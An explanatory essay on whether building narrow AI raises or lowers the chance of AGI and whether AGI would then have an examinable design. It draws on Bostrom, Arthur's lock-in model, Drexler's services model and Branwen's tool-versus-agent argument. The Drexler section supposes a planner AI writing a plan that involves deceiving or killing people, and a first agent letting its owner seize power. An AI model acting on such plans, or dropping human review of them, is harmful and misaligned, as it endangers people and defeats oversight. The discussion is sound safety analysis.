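# Whether building narrow AI makes artificial general intelligence more or less likely

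## The claim and how it could be tested

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built or trained to do one task or a limited set of related tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual tasks people do, whether it is one model or many systems working together. Some people see narrow systems as steps toward AGI, while others see them as a substitute that makes AGI less necessary.

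A further view, called the three-part claim here, is that building narrow AI neither raises nor lowers the chance that AGI will appear, but makes it more likely that AGI, if it appears, will have an examinable design. A design is examinable if people can inspect and understand its parts and the reasons for its outputs. The most similar detailed proposal is the engineer Eric Drexler's model of AI as a collection of bounded services, though Drexler does not state the claim in this form.

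If the claim is right, a funder who worries about AGI can pay for narrow systems without hastening AGI, and might improve its design. If narrow work does hasten AGI, that funding may make the problem worse.

### What counts as narrow and what counts as general

AlphaFold is a clear case of narrow AI. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids better than the world's top scientists. *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, classes AlphaFold as "Superhuman Narrow AI" because it rates how well a system performs separately from how widely it performs. The journalist George Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is also superhuman and narrow.

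No example of AGI is accepted by everyone. The leading candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. It adds that when abilities are spread over several systems, no single system necessarily has them all. Its example is the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics that OpenAI put forward in the month of Astra's release. OpenAI says that a stronger internal model produced the proof, and that Astra only helped to formalize and check it afterwards.

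The definition of AGI at the head of this section lets several systems count as AGI if they work together. If general ability can arise from many less-than-general agents working together (patchwork AGI), a narrow system may be a component of AGI. This makes the three-part claim harder to defend, because it is harder to maintain that building a narrow system has no effect on AGI's chances. Morris and colleagues also define AGI by what it can do and leave open how it works, which helps because the definition does not settle in advance whether AGI will be examinable.

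A foundation model, which falls between narrow and general AI, is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, is an example. Its basic training has a single, seemingly narrow task, predicting the next word of a text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that to do this well a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world, and that general ability comes with them. He therefore dates the arrival of AGI to the early language models. If that date is right, the first two parts of the claim are trivially true, because nothing anyone builds now can change whether AGI appears. The claim is only worth testing for a definition of AGI that no system has yet met.

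Generality is a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates it from 0 to 5. The Go-playing program AlphaGo gets a 1 because it plays one game and cannot transfer the skill to other tasks. A Waymo self-driving car gets a 2 because driving involves several related tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3 because it works across different domains. A system rated 5 could do every human cognitive task. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a finer measure, a percentage score against the abilities of a well-educated adult. Two models that are now old, GPT-4 and GPT-5, scored 27% and 57%.

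This makes both "narrow AI" and "the chance of AGI" imprecise. If a company trains a model only to write software, and the model also turns out to plan projects and prove theorems, it is hard to say whether the company built narrow AI. The chance of AGI is the chance that some system reaches a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks a system must master, though they expect it to be very high and probably less than 100%. Narrow work could make the best systems more general for years without any of them reaching the threshold.

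There is also more than one kind of generality, and a system can improve in one without improving in another. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of input data, and success on data absent from training.

Changing the definitions can reverse the verdict. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) calls a system narrow if it depends on people to adapt it to each new context, however many tasks it can do. By that definition, foundation models are mostly narrow, everyone who scales them up is "building narrow AI", and the idea that such work does not raise the chance of AGI looks plainly false. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows that the definition of AGI matters too. It uses evidence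 from 2024 and 2025 to test, under five families of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so another scorer might differ on the details. For the three-part claim, the workable definition is the ordinary one, in which narrow AI is AI intended for a limited range of tasks.

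### Questions the claim runs together

The question worth arguing about is whether narrow AI changes the chance of AGI by a given date, rather than the chance of AGI ever being built. If narrow tools for chip design brought AGI forward from 2036 to 2033, they would greatly raise the chance of AGI by 2035 without changing the long-run chance. Someone who thinks AGI is almost certain in the long run will agree, without looking at any evidence, that narrow AI hardly raises the chance of AGI ever being built.

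"Building narrow AI" is just as vague. It can mean one more project, such as another protein model, which probably changes little either way. It can also mean a whole field that builds only narrow systems, which would end deliberate attempts at AGI. The claim also does not specify what the narrow work replaces, and its truth may depend on that. A new team with new money adds to the total amount of AI research, whereas a team that leaves a general-model project takes people and computing power away from it.

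The effect of narrow work also depends on whether AGI would be built on purpose or by accident. If companies build it on purpose, narrow work matters only through the methods, chips, money and staff it supplies or takes away. If AGI could arrive by accident, narrow work might lead to it directly. AISafety.info's *Why might people build AGI rather than better narrow AIs?* suggests that, given enough time and computing power, developers who wanted only narrow systems might train one on a task that requires a broad model of the world, and get more generality than they intended. Towards Data Science's *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI* argues that few teams have a viable theory of general intelligence, so they are unlikely to find the right design by chance, and that nobody can add the missing features to a narrow design afterward. Language models are evidence against this second view,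 because training on a single prediction task gave them wide ability. But they support accidental AGI less than they seem to, because their training data covered nearly everything people write about and companies then scaled them up deliberately.

"More likely" is also ambiguous. It can mean that one thing is evidence for another, or that it helps to cause it. A drop in a barometer's mercury is evidence of a coming storm but does not help to cause it. Falling air pressure causes both, and pushing the mercury down by hand would not bring rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses this example to show why a raised probability is not enough for causation. P(storm | drop) can exceed P(storm | no drop) even though the drop has no effect on the storm, and the difference disappears when air pressure is held fixed. Narrow AI and AGI plausibly have common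 causes too, such as cheap chips and plentiful investment. Widespread narrow AI may well be evidence that AGI is near, even if no narrow system ever contributed to it. The three-part claim is about causes, so such correlations do not refute it.

### Two ways to have no effect

Building narrow AI could leave the chance of AGI unchanged either because it has no causal effect on AGI or because its effects cancel out. The stock example of cancelling effects in philosophy is birth-control pills, which raise the risk of blood clots through their chemistry but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also carries a risk of clots. Similarly, narrow AI might make AGI more likely by helping engineers design the chips that general models run on, and less likely by satisfying customers who would otherwise have paid for a general product.

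Opposing effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* describes a theorem for linear models, where each effect is a weighted sum of its causes. Under this theorem, the sets of weights that cancel exactly have measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous range would essentially never cancel. Researchers who find two variables independent therefore generally prefer the explanation that no link exists. That preference is a rule of method, and it is less compelling when there are separate reasons to believe in the links, as there seem to be here. It would be easier to defend the claim that the opposing effects are roughly equal, so that the net effect is small.

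Each version needs different evidence. One well-documented case in which a narrow project gave general AI something it would otherwise have lacked is enough to refute the "no links" version. Such a case would not refute the "cancelling links" version, which depends on the sizes of the effects. Even if the effects balance now, a change in funding or technology could upset that balance.

Averages can also hide an effect. In the philosopher Ellery Eells's scheme, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a factor is causally neutral only if it does not change the probability of an outcome in any background context. A factor that raises the probability in some contexts and lowers it in others is a mixed cause. Narrow AI might draw money away from AGI research when money is scarce, and pay for that research out of its profits when money is plentiful. These effects could cancel out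 on average and still matter a great deal to someone making a decision in one of those contexts.

### Four things people can examine

The remaining part of the claim, the more examinable design, depends on what people are examining.

- **The layout of parts:** which components a system has, what each is for, and what passes between them.
- **The computation inside a trained network:** how the numbers in it turn an input into an output. *Transparency and AGI safety* describes this as going inside the black box. If people could do it completely, they might see that a model meant to run a factory had been learning about biological weapons, and decide against using it.
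- **The reasoning a system writes out:** the steps a language model puts into words before its answer. This is text that the model generates, and it may or may not match the computation that settled the answer.
- **The outputs:** the answers and actions themselves, which people can check against facts or against other systems.

A system can be open in one of these respects and closed in another. Chemists can judge how far to trust AlphaFold by comparing its predicted shapes with shapes measured in the laboratory, but they can't learn from this how the network arrived at any one prediction. If ten such networks were joined by labelled connections, people could see how the networks were connected but not how each one reached its predictions.

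Good outputs alone do not make a design examinable, because the definition requires knowing the reasons behind them. A clear layout satisfies only the half of the definition that concerns parts. Building narrow systems affects the layout most directly, since separate tasks create natural boundaries between components. It may make the layout clearer without making the computation inside each component easier to understand.

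### Why the parts of the claim depend on each other

To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose AGI has a 0.6 probability of appearing by some date and, if it appears, a 0.2 probability of being examinable. The probability of an unexaminable AGI by that date is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

| Invented case | AGI appears | Examinable, if AGI appears | Examinable AGI | Unexaminable AGI | No AGI |
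|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Narrow work improves the design only | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| It also makes AGI more likely | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| It only prevents some unexaminable AGI | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

If narrow work doubles the chance of an examinable design and changes nothing else, the chance of an unexaminable AGI falls from 0.48 to 0.36. If the same work also raises the chance of AGI to 0.8, that chance returns to 0.48. Someone who wants AGI may still like this outcome because examinable AGI has become much more likely, but someone who fears AGI of any design will dislike it because the chance of no AGI has halved.

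In the last row, the share of possible AGIs that are examinable rises from a fifth to a third because narrow work stopped some of the opaque ones from appearing, not because anyone made an AGI more examinable. A rise in that share indicates better designs only if the chance of AGI stays the same. So how much the promise of a more examinable design is worth depends on whether narrow work raises or lowers the chance of AGI.

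### What evidence can show about a world that did not happen

The claim is about how likely AGI would be, and what design it would have, if people had built more or less narrow AI. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, but each kind of evidence bears on it in a different way.

Theory can identify a link between narrow AI and AGI and show whether it makes AGI more or less likely. It seldom shows how large the effect is, which is needed to test the claim that the effects cancel out. History can show that a method or tool passed from a narrow project to a general one. Showing that the narrow project made a difference also requires some reason to think that nobody else would have come up with the same thing at about the same time.

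Experiments are the best way to rule out common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that assigning a treatment at random cuts it off from everything that would otherwise have caused it, so a hidden third factor cannot account for the result. Researchers can do this with training runs, by giving only some models narrow training, and with people who try to understand different designs, but not with the AI industry as a whole, because there is only one. Systems in use show what companies choose to build and what people manage to examine today, but those choices have causes of their own, so a common cause could explain any correlation, as in the barometer example.

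Surveys and forecasts record what people believe about AGI's chances, but a forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't help by itself. Researchers would need to ask forecasters for two probabilities of AGI, one with more narrow AI and one with less, and specify that the extra narrow AI comes from a deliberate change while everything else starts out the same. Otherwise, a forecaster may reasonably give a higher number for the world with more narrow AI simply because that world probably has more chips.

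## What theories of technology predict

The three-part claim combines the idea that the route research takes makes little difference to whether AGI arrives with the idea that the route makes a large difference to AGI's design. These ideas seem to conflict. Someone who thinks technology follows a set course has reason to accept the first and doubt the second, while someone who thinks historical accidents shape technology has reason to doubt the first and accept the second. The claim is right only if both ideas hold for the same technology.

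### Why the route might not affect arrival

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated the first idea precisely in *The Future of Humanity*, as the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. They will obtain even the capabilities they neglect, either by an indirect route or because general progress in instruments and knowledge makes the direct route take very little effort. Bostrom compares this to pouring sand into a box, where the pouring point determines which piles rise first but the box eventually fills if the pouring continues.

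On this view, if AGI is possible, it will come whether or not anyone builds protein models or chess programs. That would support the first two parts of the claim. But Bostrom does not treat the conjecture as certain, and describes two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people try. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do it, even though other research continues. A permanent and effective ban on AGI would falsify the conjecture in the second way.

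If research might stop for good before AGI is built, anything that speeds up AGI also makes it more likely to arrive at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 5% chance of AGI and a 1% chance that research ends permanently, perhaps because civilization collapses. The probability that AGI eventually arrives is then 5/6, or 83%. If narrow work doubles the yearly chance of AGI to 10% and the chance of research ending stays at 1%, the eventual probability rises to 10/11, or 91%.

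Even if research never stops and eventually produces AGI, the probability of AGI by a given date can vary widely. With a 5% chance each year, the probability of AGI within ten years is 40%, and with a 10% chance it is 65%. After a century, both probabilities are above 99%. Bostrom accepts that funding choices can bring a capability sooner. The conjecture is therefore compatible with narrow AI having a large effect on the chance of AGI by 2035.

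The conjecture is compatible with the second idea because it is about capabilities, not the technologies that provide them. Flight, for example, is a capability that both airships and aeroplanes provide. If an opaque AGI and an examinable AGI are both possible, the conjecture implies that people will eventually be able to build either, but not which they will build first or keep using. Bostrom notes that people may not use a capability they obtain, and that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive.

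### How an early lead can decide the design

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices in a technology to shape which design prevails later. The economist W. Brian Arthur made the best-known model of it. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into a technology that isn't necessarily the best. The working paper behind it, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), explains the mechanism step by step.

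In the model, many people own outdated machines, which wear out in an unpredictable order. When a person's machine wears out, they replace it with whichever of two new technologies is worth more to them at that moment, and they keep it. A technology's worth to a person is a fixed amount, which depends on that person's needs, plus a bonus that grows with the number of people who have already adopted it. The bonus can come from experience, since engineers fix the faults that users find, or from compatibility. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting railways use it. A shared format for exchanges between AI components could work in the same way.

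Here is an invented example for AI. An opaque design is worth 10 to an adopter and an examinable design is worth 8, because it performs less well. Each earlier adopter of a design adds 0.1 to its worth. If E people have adopted the examinable design and O people the opaque one, the next person chooses the examinable design only if

8 + 0.1E > 10 + 0.1O, which means E − O > 20.

To win, the examinable design needs a lead in adopters greater than the gap in worth divided by the bonus per adopter. If it has no lead, the first adopter picks the opaque design, which makes that design more attractive to the second, and the examinable design never catches on. With a lead of 21 adopters, the examinable design wins every later choice even though it performs worse. If the gap in worth then grows from 2 to 5, the examinable design needs a lead of more than 50, so 21 is no longer enough.

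Narrow AI could influence how AGI is designed. If narrow systems consist of separate parts with clear tasks, and engineers build up tools and experience for such systems, an AGI design that people can examine starts with some of the lead it needs over other designs.

Arthur also lets adopters want different things, so the outcome depends on chance. Suppose half of them find the opaque design worth 5 more, and the other half, perhaps hospitals and banks, find the examinable design worth 2 more. They arrive in random order. At first each adopter chooses the design they prefer, so the gap in adoption is equally likely to move up or down by one each time. If the examinable design gets 51 ahead, even the first group switches to it. If it falls 21 behind, even the hospitals and banks switch to the opaque one. The chance that it gets 51 ahead before it falls 21 behind is 21/72, or 29%. With a starting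 lead of 10, the chance is 31/72, or 43%, and with a lead of 20 it is 57%. A head start too small to settle the matter can therefore still make an examinable design considerably more likely to win, and the third part of the claim is no stronger than that.

Whether a subsidy works depends on when it comes. In the simpler version, where everyone prefers the opaque design by 2, a subsidy of 3 for the first 21 adopters of the examinable design would settle the market in its favor. After 100 people have adopted the opaque design, it is worth 20 and the examinable design is still worth 8, so the same subsidy changes nothing. Arthur concludes that, in general, once one technology has locked in, the difference keeps widening and small subsidies have no effect.

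Two of the model's assumptions limit what we can learn from it about AGI. The first is that the bonus from adoption keeps growing. Arthur points out that if it levels off, the two technologies may share the market. In the example, if the bonus can never exceed 3, no lead can make up for a gap of 5. The second assumption is that everyone has to buy one technology or the other and can't wait. In the model, therefore, something always gets built, and only the choice of design is open. The model can support the third part of the claim, but it has no bearing on the first two.

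### The keyboard dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the most famous example of path dependence, the layout of the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout, moving the R to the top row so that a salesman could quickly type TYPE WRITER from that row alone.

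This gave QWERTY only a small lead. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival makers sold machines without typebars, which did not need the layout, and some offered a keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which teachers developed on Remington's layout. Typists' skills and machines had to match, so each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each new machine gave typists more reason to learn the layout. Manufacturers could also change a keyboard more cheaply than typists could relearn one, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David concludes that the market standardized too early, on the wrong system. He cites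 US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who retrained on the later Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disagree in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the record of early competition between keyboards, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak, and concluded that it is about as good as any alternative. The experiments conflict. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, the Navy reported in 1944 that typists retrained on Dvorak became up to 75% faster, but a US government study in 1956 found QWERTY at least as efficient, and research over the next two decades found little or no advantage for Dvorak.

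This rebuttal removes David's evidence that events in the 1880s kept a worse keyboard design in place, but the layout may still owe its position to the order of those events. In the terms of the invented example, the keyboards may be worth nearly the same, in which case the slightest lead is enough for one to win. The three-part claim needs more than a slight lead if examinable designs perform worse, because the early lead would then have to protect a design that some adopters have good reason to abandon. David also warns that a single story can't establish how much of the world works this way.

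### The reactor case

Nuclear power is a closer parallel, because it began with a project for a limited purpose. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan studied why most nuclear power stations have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Specialists considered other types better, including reactors that use gas or heavy water. Cowan attributes the success of light water largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily to power submarines. Light water therefore had a large head start when a civilian market appeared, and by the time the alternatives were ready, it was too well established to displace.

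This case shows that the two ideas are compatible. Submarine reactors influenced which design came to dominate, but civilian nuclear power did not depend on them. Britain opened a gas-cooled power station at Calder Hall in 1956, the year before the first large American light-water station opened. If the US Navy had chosen a different reactor, or none, people would almost certainly still have generated electricity from nuclear fission. This conclusion does not extend to military work as a whole, because Calder Hall also made plutonium for weapons. Similarly, one narrow AI project could be unnecessary for AGI even if narrow AI as a whole is necessary.

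But the reactor design that spread suited its first customer, who needed a compact reactor for submarines. Reactors in power stations on land do not need to be compact. By analogy, AGI would inherit an examinable design from narrow AI only if the people who build and buy narrow systems want one. Path dependence predicts that early designs tend to last, whatever they are like, so if engineers build up their experience on opaque networks such as AlphaFold, it would favor an opaque AGI.

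It is also uncertain how much worse light water is, because nobody knows how good the less developed alternatives would be after equal effort. Arthur makes the same point about cars, where steam engines might have turned out better than petrol engines if engineers had given them as much attention. If so, examinable AI designs may perform worse today partly because fewer people have worked on them.

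A bigger problem for the claim is that giving a design a head start also advances the technology. The Navy gave light-water reactors their lead by making them work, which also brought nuclear electricity closer. If narrow AI gives examinable designs a lead by making them more capable, it may bring AGI closer too. The arrival date of AGI would stay the same only if somebody else would have reached it by another route at about the same time.

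### Choosing which technologies come first

Even if people will eventually invent everything important, they may still be able to choose the order. Differential technological development, a principle from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, is based on this idea. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* outlines the book's argument and describes the principle as slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up beneficial ones. For example, a vaccine is more useful if it exists before the disease spreads, even if both are bound to come.

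The three-part claim applies this principle to two technologies, examinable AGI and opaque AGI. Funding narrow systems is supposed to move examinable AGI earlier in the order. But the claim also requires that the date of the first AGI stay the same, which the principle does not. Some invented dates illustrate the difficulty.

| Invented case | Opaque AGI possible | Examinable AGI possible | First AGI |
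|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2036 | 2040 | 2036, opaque |
| Narrow work speeds up the examinable design | 2036 | 2034 | 2034, examinable |
| It also draws effort away from the opaque design | 2038 | 2036 | 2036, examinable |

If narrow work only speeds up the examinable design, that design can come first only by arriving before 2036, so AGI comes sooner. To change the order but keep the date, narrow work has to speed up the examinable design and slow down the opaque one by the right amounts, which it could do by moving researchers from the opaque design to the examinable one. A supporter of differential technological development could accept an earlier date, since getting an examinable AGI two years early might be worth it to avoid an opaque one.

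Examinable AGI could also be replaced after coming first. In the last row, opaque AGI becomes possible two years after examinable AGI, and if it performs better, some people will want to switch. The examinable design would then have to keep its position, as QWERTY and light-water reactors did. Whether it can depends on how big its lead is and how much performance it gives up.

### How much an examinable design costs

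These theories don't establish how much worse, if at all, an examinable design performs than an opaque one. If the two perform equally well, a small lead from narrow AI could be decisive, but no lead will be enough if the examinable design's disadvantage outweighs any benefit that wide adoption can bring. Both results follow from the same model, so we can't use it to predict which to expect.

AI's own history includes a discouraging case in which the design that was easier to examine lost. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe how researchers neglected deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, for decades while the AI industry invested in expert systems. An expert system follows rules written by people, so it is much easier to examine than a neural network. Deep learning took over in the 2010s, helped by the spread of chips that happened to suit it, and its performance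 advantage became too large to ignore. Other examinable designs won't necessarily lose, though. A system of separate trained networks with visible exchanges between them would give up far less performance than hand-written rules do, and might give up none.

The size of the adoption bonus in AI is also uncertain. Training methods, software and staff experience build up around the dominant design, which suggests a large bonus. But a company that buys AI over the internet can often change supplier without retraining its staff, so it is less tied to a design than a typist is to a keyboard. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) reject the assumption that today's AI was inevitable, and ask which small decisions had large later effects and which alternatives were abandoned. Their starting point is reasonable, but evidence that AI could have developed differently would not show that a design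 that was easier to examine could have kept up.

The disadvantage of making a system examinable also depends on what people want to examine. Dividing a system into parts with defined tasks may be only a small disadvantage, and may even help engineers find faults. Making the computation inside each part understandable could be a much larger one. Experiments have measured the disadvantage for particular models and tasks, but nobody can yet measure it for AGI. It also depends on the law. If a law required hospitals to use only systems whose decisions they can explain, they could not use an opaque design, and the examinable one would not need a head start in that market.

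## Arguments that narrow AI could make general AI unnecessary

The simplest reason to expect narrow AI to lower the chance of AGI is that it could make people want AGI less. A company whose narrow systems already translate its documents, plan its deliveries and design its products has less to gain from a general system that does all three.

### How services could cover every task

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the most detailed version of this argument, starting from how people develop AI products. Most AI in use provides a service, performing a bounded task for a user or another system. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, returns a text and stops. Because texts can be about anything, a very good translation service might need more knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering than any person has. It would still only translate, because developers who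 optimize it for quality and efficiency leave it no computing time for anything else.

People create services through research and development, which includes tasks such as designing, training, testing and upgrading systems. If AI gradually takes over human tasks, it will take over these too. By 2017, programs were already searching for better network layouts and training methods, although people still had to define the range of options. Each automated research task is another service, and its results improve the components engineers use to build the next research services. Progress therefore speeds up without any program having to rewrite itself.

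The last step is to automate the development of new services. Suppose a port needs sea ice forecasts and no existing service provides them. A development service would take the port's requirements, train a forecaster on past records, test it and hand it over. The forecaster would not be able to build AI, and the development service would not run the port. With a good enough development service, the collection can extend to any task someone requests, which is why Drexler calls it comprehensive.

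Comprehensive services would themselves count as AGI under the definition used here, which allows for many systems working together. Drexler agrees in substance, treating "comprehensive" as effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI. Drexler considers a single general agent unnecessary, meaning one autonomous system that can do everything, modifies itself and pursues goals in the world. So even if Drexler is right, narrow AI would make that kind of AGI less likely by growing into another kind, which doesn't make AGI as a whole less likely.

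### Why a single agent might add little

Drexler concludes that general agents would offer "no compelling value", and answers two reasons for thinking them unavoidable. The first is that AI capable of improving AI will turn into a self-improving agent. Drexler replies that developers could first use any such system for ordinary development work, and would have no good reason to hide that work inside an opaque system when they can test and replace separate components. The second is that a general agent would be too useful to resist. Drexler replies that customers pay for specific results, such as a car journey, a spacecraft design or a proof, and none of these requires every ability at once. Competing companies and armies also want specific results, which AI services could supply.

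This argument assumes that services can already do everything a general agent could, so the agent would add very little. It would add more if services covered fewer tasks, and a great deal if they offered only translation and image recognition. Even with full coverage, Drexler accepts that curiosity and long-standing ambition will encourage some people to build general agents.

Drexler acknowledges that services able to develop AI could also develop general agents, which lowers the barriers to AGI, and that AGI will probably arrive unless somebody prevents it. Drexler also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and describes AGI as a possible offshoot of automated research.

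An example with invented numbers shows why this concession matters. Suppose a general agent would be worth 100 to a company, the company's existing AI services are worth 20, and the agent would cost 90 to build. The agent would add 80, which is less than its cost, so the company doesn't build it. Later the services are worth 85 and can do most of the development work, so the agent would cost 10. It would now add 15, which is more than its cost, so the company builds it. Narrow AI discourages general agents only if it reduces their added value by more than it reduces their cost.

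### Why nobody would assemble an agent from services

Drexler expects very capable services to exist before general agents do, and hopes that people will use them to build defences that make later agents less threatening. In a discussion of Drexler's model, the researcher Wei Dai asked why nobody would connect the services into an AGI, or use them to design one, as soon as that became possible. Agents would then arrive at almost the same time as the services, leaving no time to prepare. People would also have a compelling reason to build the first agent quickly if it might let its owner seize power before anyone else was ready.

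Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a summary of the model, suggested that Drexler would deny the advantage, because everyone else would have services about as capable as the agent. Dai answered that in that case no special defences against agents would be needed. Shah himself replied that the training methods of the time produced systems that optimize over a limited period, and that it was unclear how to get one that plans over the very long term. Joining such systems together would not obviously create a long-term goal. Shah imagined one service that thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another that carries out the plan's next step. Together they would be generally intelligent, but neither would pursue a goal beyond its own task.

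Dai objected that the plan itself could be dangerous. If someone asked for a cure for cancer, the first service might write a plan that involves deceiving or killing people, and the second would carry it out. Shah conceded this, but argued that people could at least read such a plan before acting on it, which they could not do with an opaque agent. Dai had in mind a developer who would remove this step to save time. Shah agreed that the question was a crux, and that the arguments were not strong enough for everyone to accept Drexler's position.

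Dai's objection is strong on the question of whether AGI appears, because a planner joined to an executor can be AGI whether or not the pair has long-term goals. In reply, Shah mostly discusses how dangerous such a system would be. Drexler argues that AGI would be delayed because single general agents require conceptual breakthroughs, while services grow out of existing methods. That argument has weakened since 2019, because companies have built language models into agents that work through long tasks with little help.

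Shah also expects that, with enough data, computing power and model size, end-to-end training would beat a system of separate services at any particular task. Separate services would handle the hardest tasks first, and integrated systems would then replace them one task at a time. Drexler replies that general ability consists of many different tasks, so nobody can train it end to end as a single task. A direct link between organic synthesis and ancient Greek, for example, would do little for either. Foundation models somewhat weaken this reply, since the same training gave them skill in both chemistry and Greek. But developers can also turn one foundation model into many bounded services, so the success of these models doesn't settle which arrangement customers will prefer.

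### Systems that act and systems that advise

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues against the related hope that people could be content with AI that only gives advice. A tool AI recommends actions for people to review and carry out, as a map program suggests a route, while an agent AI carries out the actions itself.

Part of the argument is about speed. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, and the machine's share becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

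1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If people account for half the time a process takes, making the machine's half ten times as fast makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast, and no machine can make it more than twice as fast. The owner of a tool therefore gains more by removing the person as the tool improves. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a firm that waited for human approval would be at a crippling disadvantage.

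People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

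Branwen also argues that acting helps a system learn. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to compute can learn more from the same resources, much as a medical trial that is allowed to stop early can need far fewer patients than one of fixed size. An agent can also act as a tool by giving advice and taking no other action. Branwen infers that an agent will match or beat any tool, as long as the agent has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile.

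This is a good argument against expecting everyone to be satisfied with AI that only gives advice, but it is weaker against Drexler's model, in which services can act, as factory robots and self-driving cars do. A trading program that needs no human approval is autonomous but still narrow. Competition therefore rewards autonomy more clearly than generality. Shah points out that separate research services could also improve the other services, which gives them part of the learning advantage. He still sides with Branwen overall, because removing the boundaries between services would probably bring large gains. Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

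A further argument is that good tools make later agents more capable from the start. Holden Karnofsky, whose defence of tool AI Branwen quotes, described a tool as software that calculates the best action for achieving an aim and then summarizes the result for a person. An agent makes the same calculation and then takes the action. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers who can separate the two steps can choose to have the software summarize, but they can also choose to have it act. If years of work on tools have made the calculation excellent, anyone who replaces the summary with execution immediately gets an excellent agent, and people lose the period when agents are weak enough for people to learn from their mistakes.

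How far this applies depends on the range of tasks the tools can plan. A better planner for delivery routes yields only a better delivery agent. But a tool that can plan almost any project is already close to AGI, so keeping it from carrying out its plans may delay a general agent without making one much less likely in the end.

### The economic reward for agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a study for the research organization RAND, estimated how much an economy would give up by keeping AI as a tool. In the study's Tool World, narrow AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In its Agent World, AI agents do any job at least as well as people and can multiply. Output in Agent World is

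Y = K^0.35 × [A(L + ωN)]^0.65,

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers that one agent can replace, between 1 and 10. In Tool World, N is zero. In Agent World, N grows as society buys more computing hardware. AI also affects A, which rises with research. A tool adds between 10% and 90% to a human researcher's output, while an agent is a researcher in its own right, at least as productive as a person.

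Many of these values are guesses, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges, 1,000 times, and simulated both worlds from 2025 to 2045.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median yearly growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth raise this average. At the median growth rates, Agent World's output would be about 1.7 times as large. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster because agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

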